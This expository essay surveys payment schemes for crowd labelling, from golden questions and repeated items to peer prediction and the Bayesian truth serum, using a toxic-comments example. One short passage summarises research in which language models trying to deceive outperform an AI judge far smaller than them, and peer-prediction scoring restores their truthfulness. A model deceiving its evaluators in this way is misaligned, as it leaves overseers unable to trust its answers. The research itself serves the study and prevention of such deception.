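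The other feature is that workers dislike risk. If they care only about average pay, and the requester can set the base payment freely, a rate per question achieves the ideal outcome with any number of questions. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, defend the simpler assumption that workers care only about average pay, because each crowd work task takes minutes and pays tens of cents, so luck evens out over a day. That is reasonable for small tasks on Mechanical Turk, but much less so for a contractor who can lose a job over one bad review.

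### The experiment on Prolific

Liu and colleagues tested their golden questions on 90 Prolific workers. Each worker saw nine pairs of chatbot replies from a public safety dataset and chose the safer reply in each pair. Seven were ordinary pairs, which the researchers drew at random from those where a reward model assigned at least 90% probability to the dataset's preferred reply, so that they could score workers against the dataset. The other two were golden questions, for which that probability exceeded 99.99%.

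Half of the workers saw the two golden questions unchanged. For the other half, the researchers added a line to each question saying that it was an attention check and telling the worker to select a randomly chosen reply. All workers knew that a bonus worth half the base payment depended on passing the check, which required getting both questions right.

| Type of test | Accuracy on ordinary items, passed both tests | Accuracy on ordinary items, failed at least one | Gap |
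|---|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that golden questions are better at separating good workers from bad ones. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The difference between the two gaps is only four points, and with 45 workers in each half and seven ordinary items per worker, its standard error is about five points even if passes and failures split favourably. A flaw may also have weakened the instructed checks. One question was how to use social media to make an ex-partner feel bad, and the added line told workers to select the reply that explained how, so a careful worker who followed the main instruction to choose the safer reply would have failed.

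The experiment also doesn't show that golden questions make people work harder, since every worker was eligible for a bonus and there was no comparison group. All nine pairs had fairly clear answers, so the experiment didn't test how workers treat contested items.

A bonus for passing an attention check doesn't guarantee attention. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), researchers spent almost £800 on judgements of long texts. They screened their workers, ran several pilots and paid a bonus for passing an attention check they had designed to be simple and visible, but only 24% of the workers passed. Two AI models, Gemma3 and o3-mini, passed the same check, so a pass isn't good evidence that a person did the work.

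### Golden questions when an AI model suggests the answer

If golden questions are chosen because a reward model is certain of the answers, a chatbot will probably get them right too. A worker who copies from a chatbot would therefore tend to pass them.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) analyses a related case, in which the requester's software shows workers an AI model's suggested answer. Accepting every suggestion gives the correct answer whenever the model is right, so checking adds to a worker's pay only on the few items the model gets wrong. The paper proves that when pay is proportional to accuracy, the minimum payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows in inverse proportion to the model's error rate. If the error rate falls from one in ten to one in a hundred, that minimum rises tenfold. More elaborate payment rules slow this growth but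 cannot stop it as long as pay depends only on accuracy, as it does with ordinary golden questions.

Their remedy is to plant errors by having the software show a wrong suggestion on a small random fraction of items and paying workers a bonus for correcting it. The incentive to check then depends on the size of the bonus and the number of planted errors, however accurate the model is. For toxicity labels, a requester can plant a wrong suggestion only on a comment with a clear answer. If workers use their own chatbots, the requester cannot plant errors and has to find items that the chatbots get wrong.

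### Double or nothing

Shah and Zhou use golden questions to stop workers from guessing. Their scheme adds an "I'm not sure" button that lets workers skip a question. In their example, the reward starts at 10 cents, doubles for each of three golden questions answered correctly, stays the same for each one skipped, and drops to zero if any answer is wrong. A worker who answers all three correctly earns 80 cents. Answering a question multiplies the expected reward by twice the worker's probability of being right, so it pays to answer only when that probability is above one half.

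For other cutoffs *T*, a correct answer multiplies the reward by 1/*T*. On a question with two options, everyone is at least 50% sure of one of them, so the requester must set the cutoff above 50% to make anyone skip. With a 75% cutoff, each correct answer multiplies the reward by four thirds.

Shah and Zhou prove that a mild requirement makes it necessary to drop the payment to zero after a single mistake. If a worker who gets every attempted golden question wrong must receive the minimum payment, their scheme is the only one that gives workers the right incentive to answer or skip. It also pays random guessers little. On three questions with two options each, a guesser earns an average of 10 cents out of a maximum of 80, compared with 40 cents if the requester added up a reward for each correct answer.

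They tested the scheme in nine experiments on Mechanical Turk, with 945 completed tasks divided equally among ordinary pay per correct answer, double or nothing with a skip button, and a version that also asked workers how confident they were. Workers made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted under the two new schemes, at a similar or lower cost. After majority voting, the error rate under double or nothing was often half that under ordinary pay, or lower. But workers on ordinary pay had no skip button, so part of the improvement may come from the button and not from the payment rule.

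Shah and Zhou limit their scheme to questions with one correct answer. If a requester used it to label comments for toxicity and treated the majority answer as correct, workers would have to estimate how likely the majority was to agree with them. Those who expected to be in the minority would skip the comment or give the answer they thought the majority had given.

### Asking the same question twice

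Repeating an item avoids the need for a correct answer, because the requester compares the worker's two labels with each other. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues assume that a worker who flips coins repeats a label half the time and that a careful worker repeats it with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ allows for honest changes of mind. The overall chance of a match is then

0.5 + θ × (1 − δ) / 2.

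With δ = 0.1, this is 0.95 for a fully attentive worker and 0.50 for a coin-flipper, however much workers disagree with one another.

The usual alternative is to have an expert relabel a sample of the worker's items. In the toxic-comments example, an expert who reacts to comments like any other honest worker would agree with a fully attentive worker only 70% of the time, and with a coin-flipper 50% of the time. By the formulas in the paper, one repeated comment gives about as much information on a worker with θ = 0.8 as nine expert checks. On three of four real preference datasets, Liu and colleagues calculate that even an ideal expert would need to inspect between 100 and 500 labels to judge one worker with reasonable reliability. They note that if each worker produces 1,000 labels a week, a company that could afford this might as well hire the experts to do the labelling.

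The size of δ depends on the person and the task. In *ToxiFrench* (2025), the main annotator of a set of French comments relabelled 500 of them for toxicity and gave the same answer 97–98% of the time, which corresponds to a δ of about 0.05. This annotator was closely involved in the project, and paid workers with weak opinions will be less consistent. The requester also cannot tell a high δ from a low θ.

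A more serious weakness is the assumption that careless workers answer at random. Liu and colleagues propose a bonus for workers whose two labels match often enough. Once workers know about it, the easiest way to earn it is to click the same button every time, so that all their labels match. The requester can catch some of this by swapping the order of two chatbot replies when the pair is repeated, but that wouldn't catch a worker who always picks the longer reply. Repeats are therefore safer as a check that workers don't expect, or alongside golden questions. In *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025), workers labelled the emotion in recorded speech, and every set included two golden recordings and one repeat.

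### Using checked workers to check others

Golden questions cost money, because the requester pays for labels that it already has. Goel and Faltings reduce the cost by giving them to only a few workers. Their scheme, Deep Bayesian Trust, works in rounds:

1. A few workers each label a batch that contains golden questions and new items. The requester uses the golden questions to estimate how accurate each worker is.
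2. The next workers label batches that share some of those new items. The requester compares their labels with the first group's and works out their accuracy, allowing for the first group's known errors.
3. The second group's labels on other items serve to check a third group, and so on.

Suppose the first worker is right 90% of the time, whichever answer is true, and a second worker agrees with the first on 74% of shared items. If the second worker's accuracy is *a*, the two should agree with probability 0.9*a* + 0.1(1 − *a*), so *a* is 0.8. The first worker can be inaccurate, as long as the requester knows how often they are wrong and their labels are correlated with the truth.

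Under Goel and Faltings' scheme, pay on a yes-or-no task is proportional to a worker's accuracy on items whose true answer is yes, plus their accuracy on items whose true answer is no, minus 1. Someone who always clicks "yes" scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and a coin-flipper also scores zero on average. Honest work therefore pays best whatever other workers do, as long as the pay covers the effort. In a simulation, giving 30 golden questions to five workers was enough to start a chain that scored 25, 125 and then 625 others, even though many of them were guessing or reversing their answers. In a small study on Mechanical Turk, workers under the scheme spent longer on hard language questions and answered more accurately.

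The calculation assumes that each item has a true answer and that workers' errors are independent once that answer is known. Neither assumption holds for toxicity. Two workers with the same politics will agree on contested comments more often than their accuracy on golden questions predicts, and someone with unusual but sincere views will appear inaccurate and earn less.

### Honest on easy items, dishonest on contested ones

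Goel and Faltings prove their result only for workers who treat every item in a batch the same way. The coin-flip model makes a similar assumption, since it gives each worker one θ for all items. These assumptions are reasonable for a worker who is bored or in a hurry, but they fail for one who reads everything and misreports selectively.

Suppose a worker in the toxic-comments example wants the trained filter to be lenient. They label obvious comments honestly and call every contested comment "not toxic". Golden questions cannot catch this, because a contested comment cannot be a golden question. Repeated questions also miss it, as they miss any lie that follows a fixed rule. The share of comments that this worker labels toxic falls from 25% to about 6%, but an honest worker who is hard to offend could produce the same labels.

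## Paying for agreement and the first peer-prediction scheme

Requesters can compare a worker's label on a contested comment with other workers' labels on it, even though the comment can't serve as a golden question. The simplest payment scheme based on this comparison is output agreement, which pays a worker a bonus for matching another worker's report.

Output agreement has had one famous success, the ESP game, in which two players separately typed words for the same picture and scored when they typed the same word. Waggoner and Chen (2014) report in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* that the game collected labels for more than 100 million images. But they point out that a player who recognises a woodcock may type "bird", because the partner may not know the species.

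### When agreement pay rewards honesty

The same caution does more damage to toxicity labels. In the toxic-comments example, a worker who finds a comment toxic has an incentive to label it "not toxic", since that raises the chance of a match from 0.4 to 0.6. Someone who always answers "not toxic" earns the bonus on 75% of comments without reading any of them, compared with 70% for an honest worker. If workers respond to the bonus, the requester gets no "toxic" labels.

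Paying for agreement has a truthful equilibrium if workers, whatever their signal, think a peer is more likely to have the same signal than any other. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) calls such signals self-dominating. With two labels, this means workers on each side must expect to be in the majority. Workers who find a comment harmless think a peer will agree with probability 0.8, but those who find it toxic put the probability at only 0.4, so their signals aren't self-dominating.

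The condition would hold for a more toxic collection. If one comment in five seemed toxic to 90% of workers, and the rest were mild as before, a worker who found a comment toxic would expect a peer to agree about 65% of the time. Honest reporting would then pay best as long as the peer was also honest. Paying for agreement therefore suits items that most people react to in the same way, but fails on contested items, where the requester most needs workers' own opinions.

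Waggoner and Chen find that output agreement instead elicits answers based on workers' common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if all workers know it, all know that the others know it, and so on. They prove that there is always an equilibrium in which workers give the answer their common knowledge supports, and anyone who switches alone does strictly worse. In the toxic-comments example, no worker can be sure how another reacted to a comment, so common knowledge consists only of the overall percentages, which favour "not toxic" for every comment.

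In one of their examples, both workers end up labelling every item A, even when both know it is B. The right label is A for 40% of items and B for 60%. The first worker always knows which it is. The second recognises some of the B items, amounting to 25% of all items, but cannot tell the other B items from the A items. An unclear item is slightly more likely to be A (53%), so the second worker says A. When the first worker sees a B item, the second probably (58%) finds it unclear and will say A, so the first says A too. Since the first worker now always says A, the second does best to say A even on the items they recognise as B.

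Waggoner and Chen prove that no scheme can guarantee a strict equilibrium that elicits more than common knowledge unless it has a correct answer to check against or assumes something about what workers know. Suppose one worker understands the slang in a comment and the worker's peers don't. The peers' reports are the same whatever the slang means, so pay based on those reports cannot give the first worker a strict reason to change their report with the meaning.

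### Scoring the forecast behind a report

The scheme that gave peer prediction its name comes from Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. It assumes that the requester knows how workers' signals are related, and it has three steps:

1. The worker submits a label.
2. The requester works out how likely a peer is to give each label, supposing that the first worker's label is honest.
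3. The requester pays the worker according to how well this forecast fits the peer's actual report.

In the toxic-comments example, the label "toxic" counts as a forecast that the peer will say "toxic" with probability 0.4, and the label "not toxic" as a forecast of 0.2. A worker who reports "toxic" is now betting that the peer is more likely than usual to agree, rather than that the peer will agree. The requester does the calculations, and the worker has to trust that they are correct.

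The third step needs a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. A scoring rule is proper if people get their highest expected score by forecasting the probabilities they actually believe, and strictly proper if every other forecast gives them less. One strictly proper rule is the quadratic score,

2*p*(*x*) − Σ *p*(*y*)²,

where *p*(*x*) is the probability that the forecast gave to the report the peer actually made, and the sum runs over all the reports the peer could have made. If the worker's real beliefs are *q*, the expected score is

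2 Σ *q*(*y*)*p*(*y*) − Σ *p*(*y*)² = Σ *q*(*y*)² − Σ (*q*(*y*) − *p*(*y*))².

The first sum on the right doesn't depend on the forecast. The second is the squared distance between the forecast and the worker's beliefs, which is zero only when the two match, so the worker does best by forecasting *q*. Without the subtracted term in the original formula, the rule would not be proper. A worker who thought "not toxic" was 60% likely would do best by forecasting it at 100%, much as output agreement pushes workers towards the more likely label.

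For the two labels, the rule gives these scores:

| Report | Implied chance that the peer says "toxic" | Score if the peer says "toxic" | Score if the peer says "not toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Toxic" | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| "Not toxic" | 0.2 | −0.28 | 0.92 |

A worker who finds the comment toxic expects 0.4 × 0.28 + 0.6 × 0.68 = 0.52 from saying so, and 0.4 × (−0.28) + 0.6 × 0.92 = 0.44 from denying it. A worker who doesn't find it toxic expects 0.68 from honesty and 0.60 from lying. Honesty pays 0.08 more in both cases, which is twice the square of the gap between the two forecasts. If one person's reaction revealed nothing about another's, the forecasts would be identical and honesty would pay no more than lying.

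Miller and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under any strictly proper rule. They illustrate it with the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. In their example, a buyer who had a bad experience with a product still thinks the next buyer is 54% likely to have a good one, so a bonus for agreement would lead the unhappy buyer to hide the complaint. Under the logarithmic score, complaining honestly earns −0.69 on average and hiding the complaint earns −0.75. The rule's drawback is that the penalty grows without limit as the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome approaches zero.

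Multiplying all the scores by a constant makes the rewards larger without changing which report is best. Miller and colleagues use this to pay for effort, and show that a large enough multiplier always makes reading worthwhile if the other workers read and report honestly.

For toxicity labels the multiplier must be very large. An honest worker averages 0.25 × 0.52 + 0.75 × 0.68 = 0.64, and someone who clicks "not toxic" without reading averages 0.62 against honest peers, so reading adds only 0.02 to the average score. If a worker values the effort of reading a comment at 10 cents, the requester must pay at least $5 per point of score. If the requester also adds a fixed sum so that no worker ever owes money, the average honest label costs $4.60. The cost is so high because one peer's opinion is weak evidence of whether a worker read a comment that people disagree about.

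### Knowing how opinions are related

Critics object that the requester must know how often two honest workers would give each pair of labels (the joint distribution of opinions). A requester who knew this for a new kind of comment would have little need to ask so many people.

Miller and colleagues reply that a requester can often estimate it from past ratings. They suggest sorting products by the share of users who rated them highly, for instance into nine types from 10% to 90%, and counting how common each type is. The requester can compute the forecasts from these counts. For toxicity, a requester could do the same with earlier comments that many people have labelled.

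The estimate doesn't have to be exact. Under the quadratic score, a worker expects to earn more by reporting the label whose forecast is closer to their own belief. In the toxic-comments example, those beliefs are 0.4 and 0.2, so honesty remains the best choice as long as the midpoint of the requester's two forecasts lies between 0.2 and 0.4. If a fifth of the past workers had clicked "not toxic" on everything, the requester would use forecasts of 0.32 and 0.17. Their midpoint is about 0.25, so honesty would still be the best choice.

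An estimate from the wrong kind of comments does more harm. If past labels came from a nastier forum, they might give forecasts of 0.6 for a "toxic" report and 0.3 for a "not toxic" one. A worker who found a comment toxic but whose own forecast was 0.4 would then earn more by falsely reporting "not toxic", because 0.4 is closer to 0.3 than to 0.6.

Workers may also disagree with the requester about how common each opinion is. A worker who believes that most other workers are unusually hard to offend, for example, will adjust their label to move the forecast towards that belief. Miller and colleagues propose letting workers state such beliefs separately, preferably before they see the item. Later schemes don't need prior knowledge, because they ask workers for predictions or estimate how opinions are related from many tasks at once. But given Waggoner and Chen's result, the requester must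 still assume something about that relation.

### When nobody reads the comments

The other main objection is that honesty is only one of several equilibria, and not the best paid. If every worker always says "not toxic", each scores 0.92 on every comment without having to read it, compared with an average of 0.64 when everyone is honest. This is an equilibrium because a worker who switched to "toxic" while the others did not would score only 0.68. Everyone saying "toxic" is also an equilibrium, but it pays only 0.28.

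Jurca and Faltings, in *Eliminating Undesired Equilibrium Points from Incentive Compatible Reputation Mechanisms*, found the same problem in a web service example. Under another proper scoring rule, users who always report a good experience earn 0.95, while a user who honestly reports a good experience among honest peers can expect to earn 0.79.

Changing the scoring rule cannot solve this for two labels and one peer. For honesty to be an equilibrium, a worker must earn more by matching the peer than by differing, whichever label the peer gives. Everyone choosing the same label is then an equilibrium too. Honest workers sometimes differ and earn less when they do, so on average they always earn less than they would if everyone chose the label that pays more for a match. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) describes the resulting worry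 that such payments could lead otherwise honest workers to misreport.

Miller and colleagues reply that a requester can subtract another worker's score from each worker's own, so that the payments add up to zero and workers as a group can't earn more by colluding. But if everyone always says "not toxic", each worker nets zero without reading, which is what honest workers average after reading. They also suggest picking each worker's peer at random after the reports are in, and sending suspicious patterns to an outside expert. Random matching makes it harder for a small group to coordinate, but it doesn't stop a whole workforce from giving the same label.

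In *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, Jurca and Faltings (2009) compare each report with those of several peers and stop rewarding unanimity. Their scheme pays the most when all but one of the peers agree with the worker. With four workers per comment, a worker who answered "not toxic" would earn money when exactly one of the other three said "toxic", and a worker who answered "toxic" would earn money when exactly two did. If everyone said "not toxic", nobody would earn anything, and a lone dissenter would get a token payment. The method needs at least four workers because fewer peers can't split in enough different ways for each label to be rewarded for a different split.

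In their example, customers rate a plumber. Good plumbers satisfy 90% of customers and bad ones 15%, and customers think there is an 80% chance that this one is good. If each report is compared with one other customer's, the requester can pay $1.54 when both say "good" and $2.62 when both say "bad". When the other customers are honest, an honest report earns $1 more on average than a lie, and honest customers average about $1.40. But if all the customers say "bad", they get $2.62 each.

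With four customers, one design makes honesty the only equilibrium in which everyone follows the same fixed rule. It pays up to $12.37 for a single report and about $1.82 on average. A weaker design allows the other equilibria but ensures that none pays everyone more than honesty does. It pays up to $4.52 for a single report and about $1.30 on average.

These designs also depend on knowing the joint distribution, and Jurca and Faltings consider only workers who follow fixed rules, not ones who randomise. This restriction matters because Waggoner and Chen show that some uninformative equilibrium is practically unavoidable, though it may be one where workers choose labels at random in particular proportions. If all the workers collude and can share the money, they will pick whatever reports pay the group most, and no payment scheme based only on their reports can stop them.

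### Using spot checks alone

In earlier work, Jurca and Faltings instead replace the peer's report with a trusted one some of the time. For a toxicity label, the trusted report could come from an employee who reads the comment and gives an honest opinion. That opinion need not be correct, as long as it is related to the worker's opinion in the way an honest peer's would be.

Checking some labels like this weakens the incentive to follow the crowd, but making honesty pay can take many checks. Suppose again that all the other workers always say "not toxic". Under the quadratic score, a worker who finds a comment toxic gains 0.08 by saying so if she is compared with a trusted reader, but loses 0.24 if she is compared with a peer. Honesty therefore pays only if more than three quarters of the comparisons are with trusted readers.

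Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argue that a requester who has trusted readers should drop the peer comparisons, score a random share of labels against the trusted readers' labels, and pay a flat sum for the rest. Other workers' reports then have no effect on a worker's pay, so whether honesty is worthwhile doesn't depend on what the others do. In the toxic-comments example, if reading took no effort, checking any share of the labels, however small, would be enough. If the effort of reading were as bad for a worker as losing 0.01 points, the requester would have to check half the labels, compared with 87.5% if peer prediction scored the unchecked ones.

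Gao and colleagues prove a general version of this comparison. Suppose that, when effort is no burden and nobody checks the work, workers have an equilibrium based on an effortless strategy that pays better than honesty. Making honesty the best-paid equilibrium under peer prediction then takes at least as many spot checks as flat pay requires. This is because a scheme with peer prediction has to draw a worker away from what everyone else is doing, while spot checks with flat pay only have to persuade the worker to make the effort. The proof covers schemes that work without knowing the distribution of opinions. It does not cover the 2005 scheme or the designs by Jurca and Faltings, although the arithmetic for the toxic-comments example supports the same conclusion.

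They also show why workers might coordinate without agreeing to. In their main example, students grade one another's essays and can see an essay's length and grammar at a glance. Comments have similar features, and workers could label a comment "toxic" whenever it contains a swear word. Checking for swear words takes little effort, and all workers who do it get the same answer. If a quarter of the comments contain swear words, workers who follow this rule average 0.76 under the quadratic score, still well above the 0.64 that honest workers average. They would be harder to catch than workers who always say "not toxic", because they would label 25% of comments toxic, which is the expected share.

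Gao and colleagues prove that no scheme can rule this out if it uses only workers' reports and no knowledge of the distribution, because the reports alone don't reveal which signal workers based them on. If workers can reach an equilibrium by basing their reports on either honest opinions or swear words, the swear-word equilibrium may pay more, and it takes less effort.

How much this counts against peer prediction depends on what workers would do without checks. If they expect one another to be honest, peer prediction gives them a reason to be honest without the trusted readers that spot checks need. Gao and colleagues also assume that the requester's only cost is the checks, which is reasonable when workers are rewarded with grades or points but not with cash. If a requester checks 5% of toxicity labels and reading costs a worker 10 cents, each point of score on a checked label has to be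 worth at least $100. The average stakes per label are the same as under peer prediction, but they fall on one label in twenty, so workers face much more risk. The argument for spot checks is therefore strongest when a worker labels hundreds of comments, because good and bad luck can average out.

### Scoring AI models' answers

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies the same idea to AI models. It scores a model's answer by how much it helps a weaker "expert" model predict another model's answer to the same question, measured as the increase in the log probability the expert gives that other answer. Training on these scores restored most of the truthfulness that a model with 8 billion parameters had lost through earlier malicious training, with an expert of only 0.135 billion parameters. When models were trying to deceive, an AI judge that rated their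 answers directly did worse than random guessing if the models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times the expert's size.

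## Asking workers to predict other people's answers

The 2005 scheme works only if the requester knows how workers' opinions are related. In 2004, Dražen Prelec of MIT had published a method in the journal *Science* that gets this information from the workers. Under his Bayesian truth serum, each worker gives a label and a forecast of the share of workers who will choose each label.

The score has two parts. The information score depends only on the worker's label:

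ln(actual share of workers who chose the label / geometric mean of all forecasts for it).

The geometric mean of *n* forecasts is the *n*th root of their product. The score is positive if the label is more common than workers collectively forecast, and negative if it is less common.

The forecast score rewards accuracy. It adds up, over all the labels,

actual share × ln(forecast share / actual share).

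The forecast score is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other. It is a form of the logarithmic score, so workers do best by forecasting what they believe. To get the total score, the requester multiplies the forecast score by a positive weight of their choice and adds the information score.

### Why people expect their own opinion to beat the forecast

In the toxic-comments example, a worker who finds a comment toxic forecasts that 40% of workers will call it toxic, and a worker who doesn't forecasts 20%. The first worker expects most of her peers to forecast 20%, so she thinks the average forecast will be about 28%, lower than her own 40%. By the same reasoning, the second worker expects 80% of workers to answer "not toxic" and the average forecast for that answer to be 76%. Each worker therefore expects their own label to be more common than the average forecast, and the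 other label to be less common.

Psychologists have long observed this pattern and call it the false consensus effect. People who choose an option give higher estimates of its popularity than people who reject it, even if neither group thinks it has a majority. *Cross-Cultural Examination of the False Consensus Effect* cites a meta-analysis of 155 tests that found the effect highly reliable and moderate in size. The effect was larger in *Reconstructing individual responses to direct questions*, where people who said that a statement was true of themselves and people who said it was false differed by 1.2 standard deviations in their estimates of how many others would agree with it.

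Psychologists treated the effect as a reasoning error until Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that people are right to treat their own response as evidence about others (Krueger and Clement, 1994). The serum's theory follows Dawes. But a plain bias would push workers in the same direction, because anyone who overestimates the support for their own view will expect that view to be more common than forecast.

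The table shows the scores when very many honest workers label each comment.

| Comment and label | Actual share | Geometric mean forecast | Information score | Forecast score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested, "toxic" | 50% | 28% | 0.57 | −0.02 |
| Contested, "not toxic" | 50% | 69% | −0.33 | −0.22 |
| Mild, "toxic" | 10% | 21% | −0.76 | −0.23 |
| Mild, "not toxic" | 90% | 78% | 0.15 | −0.04 |

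A worker who finds a comment toxic thinks it is 75% likely to be contested. Her expected information score is 0.75 × 0.57 + 0.25 × (−0.76) = 0.24 if she answers "toxic" and −0.21 if she answers "not toxic". A worker who doesn't find the comment toxic thinks it is 25% likely to be contested. Her expected score is 0.03 if she answers honestly and −0.43 if she lies.

A minority answer can earn the most. If only 40% of workers called a comment toxic and the forecasts stayed the same, "toxic" would score 0.42 and "not toxic" −0.17. Output agreement would have paid the majority. The higher score doesn't make the minority right, because the example has no right answers.

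### Why honesty wins in a large crowd

The geometric mean may look arbitrary, but it makes the proof work. Bayes' rule lets us rewrite both the actual share of a label and the forecasts for it in terms of what a person with that opinion would believe. After some terms cancel, the information score for a label equals

ln P(actual kind of comment | opinion) − average of ln P(peer's label | opinion),

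plus an amount that is the same for every label. Here "opinion" is the one the worker reports, and the average runs over all the peers' labels.

A worker who reports an opinion is in effect making two forecasts, one of what kind of comment this is and one of what a peer will say about it. The serum rewards accuracy in the first and penalises it in the second. A false report makes both forecasts worse, so the worker loses on the first and gains on the second. The loss is at least as large as the gain, because peers' labels depend on the kind of comment, and a worker's opinion can't reveal more about a peer's label than about the comment. For a worker who finds a comment toxic, lying lowers the score by 0.55 on the first forecast and raises it by 0.10 on the second. The net loss of 0.45 is the gap between 0.24 and −0.21.

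If the requester weights both parts of the score equally, the second term cancels out, and the total score ranks labels by how much probability the people who chose them gave to the comment's actual kind. *Honesty via Choice-Matching* (Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, 2019) calls this a bonus property because it lets a requester identify experts when a question has a hidden true answer.

With equal weights, the workers' scores add up to zero, whatever they report. If everyone says "not toxic" and forecasts 100% for it, each worker scores zero, which is also the average for honest workers. Colluding therefore earns nothing extra, but it saves the effort of reading. A requester can make honest workers score more than colluders by giving the forecast score less weight. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026), which uses the serum as a training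 reward for language models, proves that a group that agrees on a common answering rule cannot earn a higher information score than honest workers. In the toxic-comments example, honest workers average 0.08 on the information score and −0.08 on the forecast score. Halving the weight of the forecast score would leave them with 0.04, compared with zero for a group that always says "not toxic". The serum therefore handles the uninformative equilibrium better than the 2005 scheme, which pays such a group more than honest workers.

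### When opinions don't predict forecasts

The proof assumes that the crowd is large, that all workers start with the same beliefs about how comments and reactions vary (a common prior), and that workers with the same signal have the same beliefs about everyone else. It also assumes that workers with different signals make different forecasts.

That last condition can fail if workers know too much. Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *The False Consensus Effect*, found that the effect disappeared when people could see representative information about others' choices, and returned when they had to make a small effort to retrieve it. A requester who shows workers a running tally of labels would therefore weaken the incentive to be honest. Knowing that 25% of all comments get a "toxic" label doesn't weaken it, because workers still don't know which kind of comment they are looking at. But if they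 can recognise a contested comment, as they may with one about abortion or immigration, workers on both sides will forecast 50%, and both labels will have an information score of zero.

The assumption that workers with the same signal have the same beliefs is even less realistic. A worker who is hard to offend might not find a comment toxic, but be 90% sure that it is contested because she can see that it will divide people. If everyone else behaves as in the example, she expects 0.44 from saying "toxic" and −0.28 from answering honestly. Any worker who thinks a comment is slightly more likely than not to be contested does best to call it toxic, whatever their own reaction. The serum rewards people for reporting the opinion that best fits their view of the crowd, which matches their own opinion only if they learn about the crowd mainly from their own reaction.

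### Small groups

Prelec's guarantee holds for a large enough crowd, but the size needed depends on the workers' beliefs, which the requester doesn't know. In *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, Witkowski and Parkes (2014) give a three-person example in which someone who had a good experience expects a score of −0.45 for reporting it honestly and 0.30 for calling it bad.

With few workers, the actual share of a label is noisy. The finite version of the formula also adds one imaginary vote for each label, which avoids taking the logarithm of zero but inflates the share of rare labels. Under that formula, honesty is the best choice in the toxic-comments example only when at least ten workers label each comment. With fewer, a worker who finds a comment harmless would do better to call it toxic. A label's information score also becomes infinite if one worker forecasts 0% for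 it and others choose it, because its geometric mean forecast is then zero.

Witkowski and Parkes's robust version works for any group of three or more. The worker still gives a label and a forecast, and the requester calculates the score for the label as follows:

1. Take a second worker's forecast of the share who will say "toxic".
2. Raise it if the first worker said "toxic", and lower it by the same amount if not. The amount is the distance from the forecast to 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer.
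3. Score the adjusted forecast against a third worker's label, using the quadratic score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

The requester also scores the first worker's own forecast against the third worker's label.

Suppose the second worker forecasts 40%, which means she found the comment toxic. The adjusted forecast will be 80% or 0%. If the first worker knew the second worker's opinion, he would put the chance that the third says "toxic" at 47.5% if he found the comment toxic himself, and at 35% if he didn't. The first figure is closer to 80% and the second to 0%. The quadratic score is higher on average for the closer forecast, so he expects to score more by answering honestly in both cases. The same is true if the second worker forecasts 20%. The method works because the second worker's forecast always lies between the two beliefs the first worker could hold. On average, a worker who finds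 the comment toxic scores 0.12 points more by answering honestly than by lying, and one who doesn't scores 0.04 more.

The payments can't be negative, and the formula works for any forecast. But the uninformative equilibrium is a bigger problem than in the original. Workers who all say "not toxic" and forecast 0% for "toxic" each get the maximum score of 2, while honest workers average 1.60. For groups of four or more, Witkowski and Parkes suggest fixing the total budget, leaving one randomly chosen worker out of the scoring and giving that worker whatever the others don't earn. No equilibrium then pays more than honesty, but workers who collude without reading still earn as much as honest ones.

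### Workers with different prior beliefs

In *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, Witkowski and Parkes drop the assumption that workers start with the same beliefs. They ask each worker to forecast another worker's opinion of an item, both before and after seeing it. In their example, someone who orders a camera thinks another buyer is 59% likely to be happy with it. The camera disappoints, and the buyer lowers the forecast to 34%. The requester infers from the drop that the buyer's experience was bad, without asking for an opinion. It pays the buyer for the accuracy of both forecasts, measured against another buyer's inferred experience. Each buyer's pay depends only on forecasts, so it doesn't matter if buyers start with different beliefs.

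A simpler version replaces the second forecast with an ordinary label. The requester adjusts the first forecast up or down according to the label and scores the result. In the toxic-comments example, a worker who starts at 25% could end up with 55% after saying "toxic" and 15% after saying "not toxic". The worker's real beliefs would be 40% and 20%, so the honest label gives the closer figure each time. The requester must know a minimum for how much workers' opinions change their forecasts, because with too large an adjustment, a worker would do better by giving the same label every time.

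A website can easily hide a comment until the worker has made a forecast. Before seeing the comment, the worker can base a forecast on little except the overall share of toxic comments, so one forecast might be enough for a whole batch. For comparisons, the requester may not need to ask for a forecast. Witkowski and Parkes suggest that a worker who is about to compare two options has no reason to favour either, so the requester can assume a forecast of 50%. This would suit chatbot replies shown in random order.

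Neither version handles workers who are hard to offend. Both versions allow workers to have different beliefs about the crowd, but still assume that each worker treats her own reaction as typical. If a worker sees a comment that she finds harmless but expects others to hate, she raises her forecast, and the requester wrongly infers that she found the comment toxic.

### More than two labels

Both of Witkowski and Parkes's schemes handle only two labels. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2013) extends the robust serum to any number of labels. The extended scheme pays a worker for giving the same label as one peer, and divides the payment by the peer's forecast for that label. The worker also gets a separate score for their own forecast.

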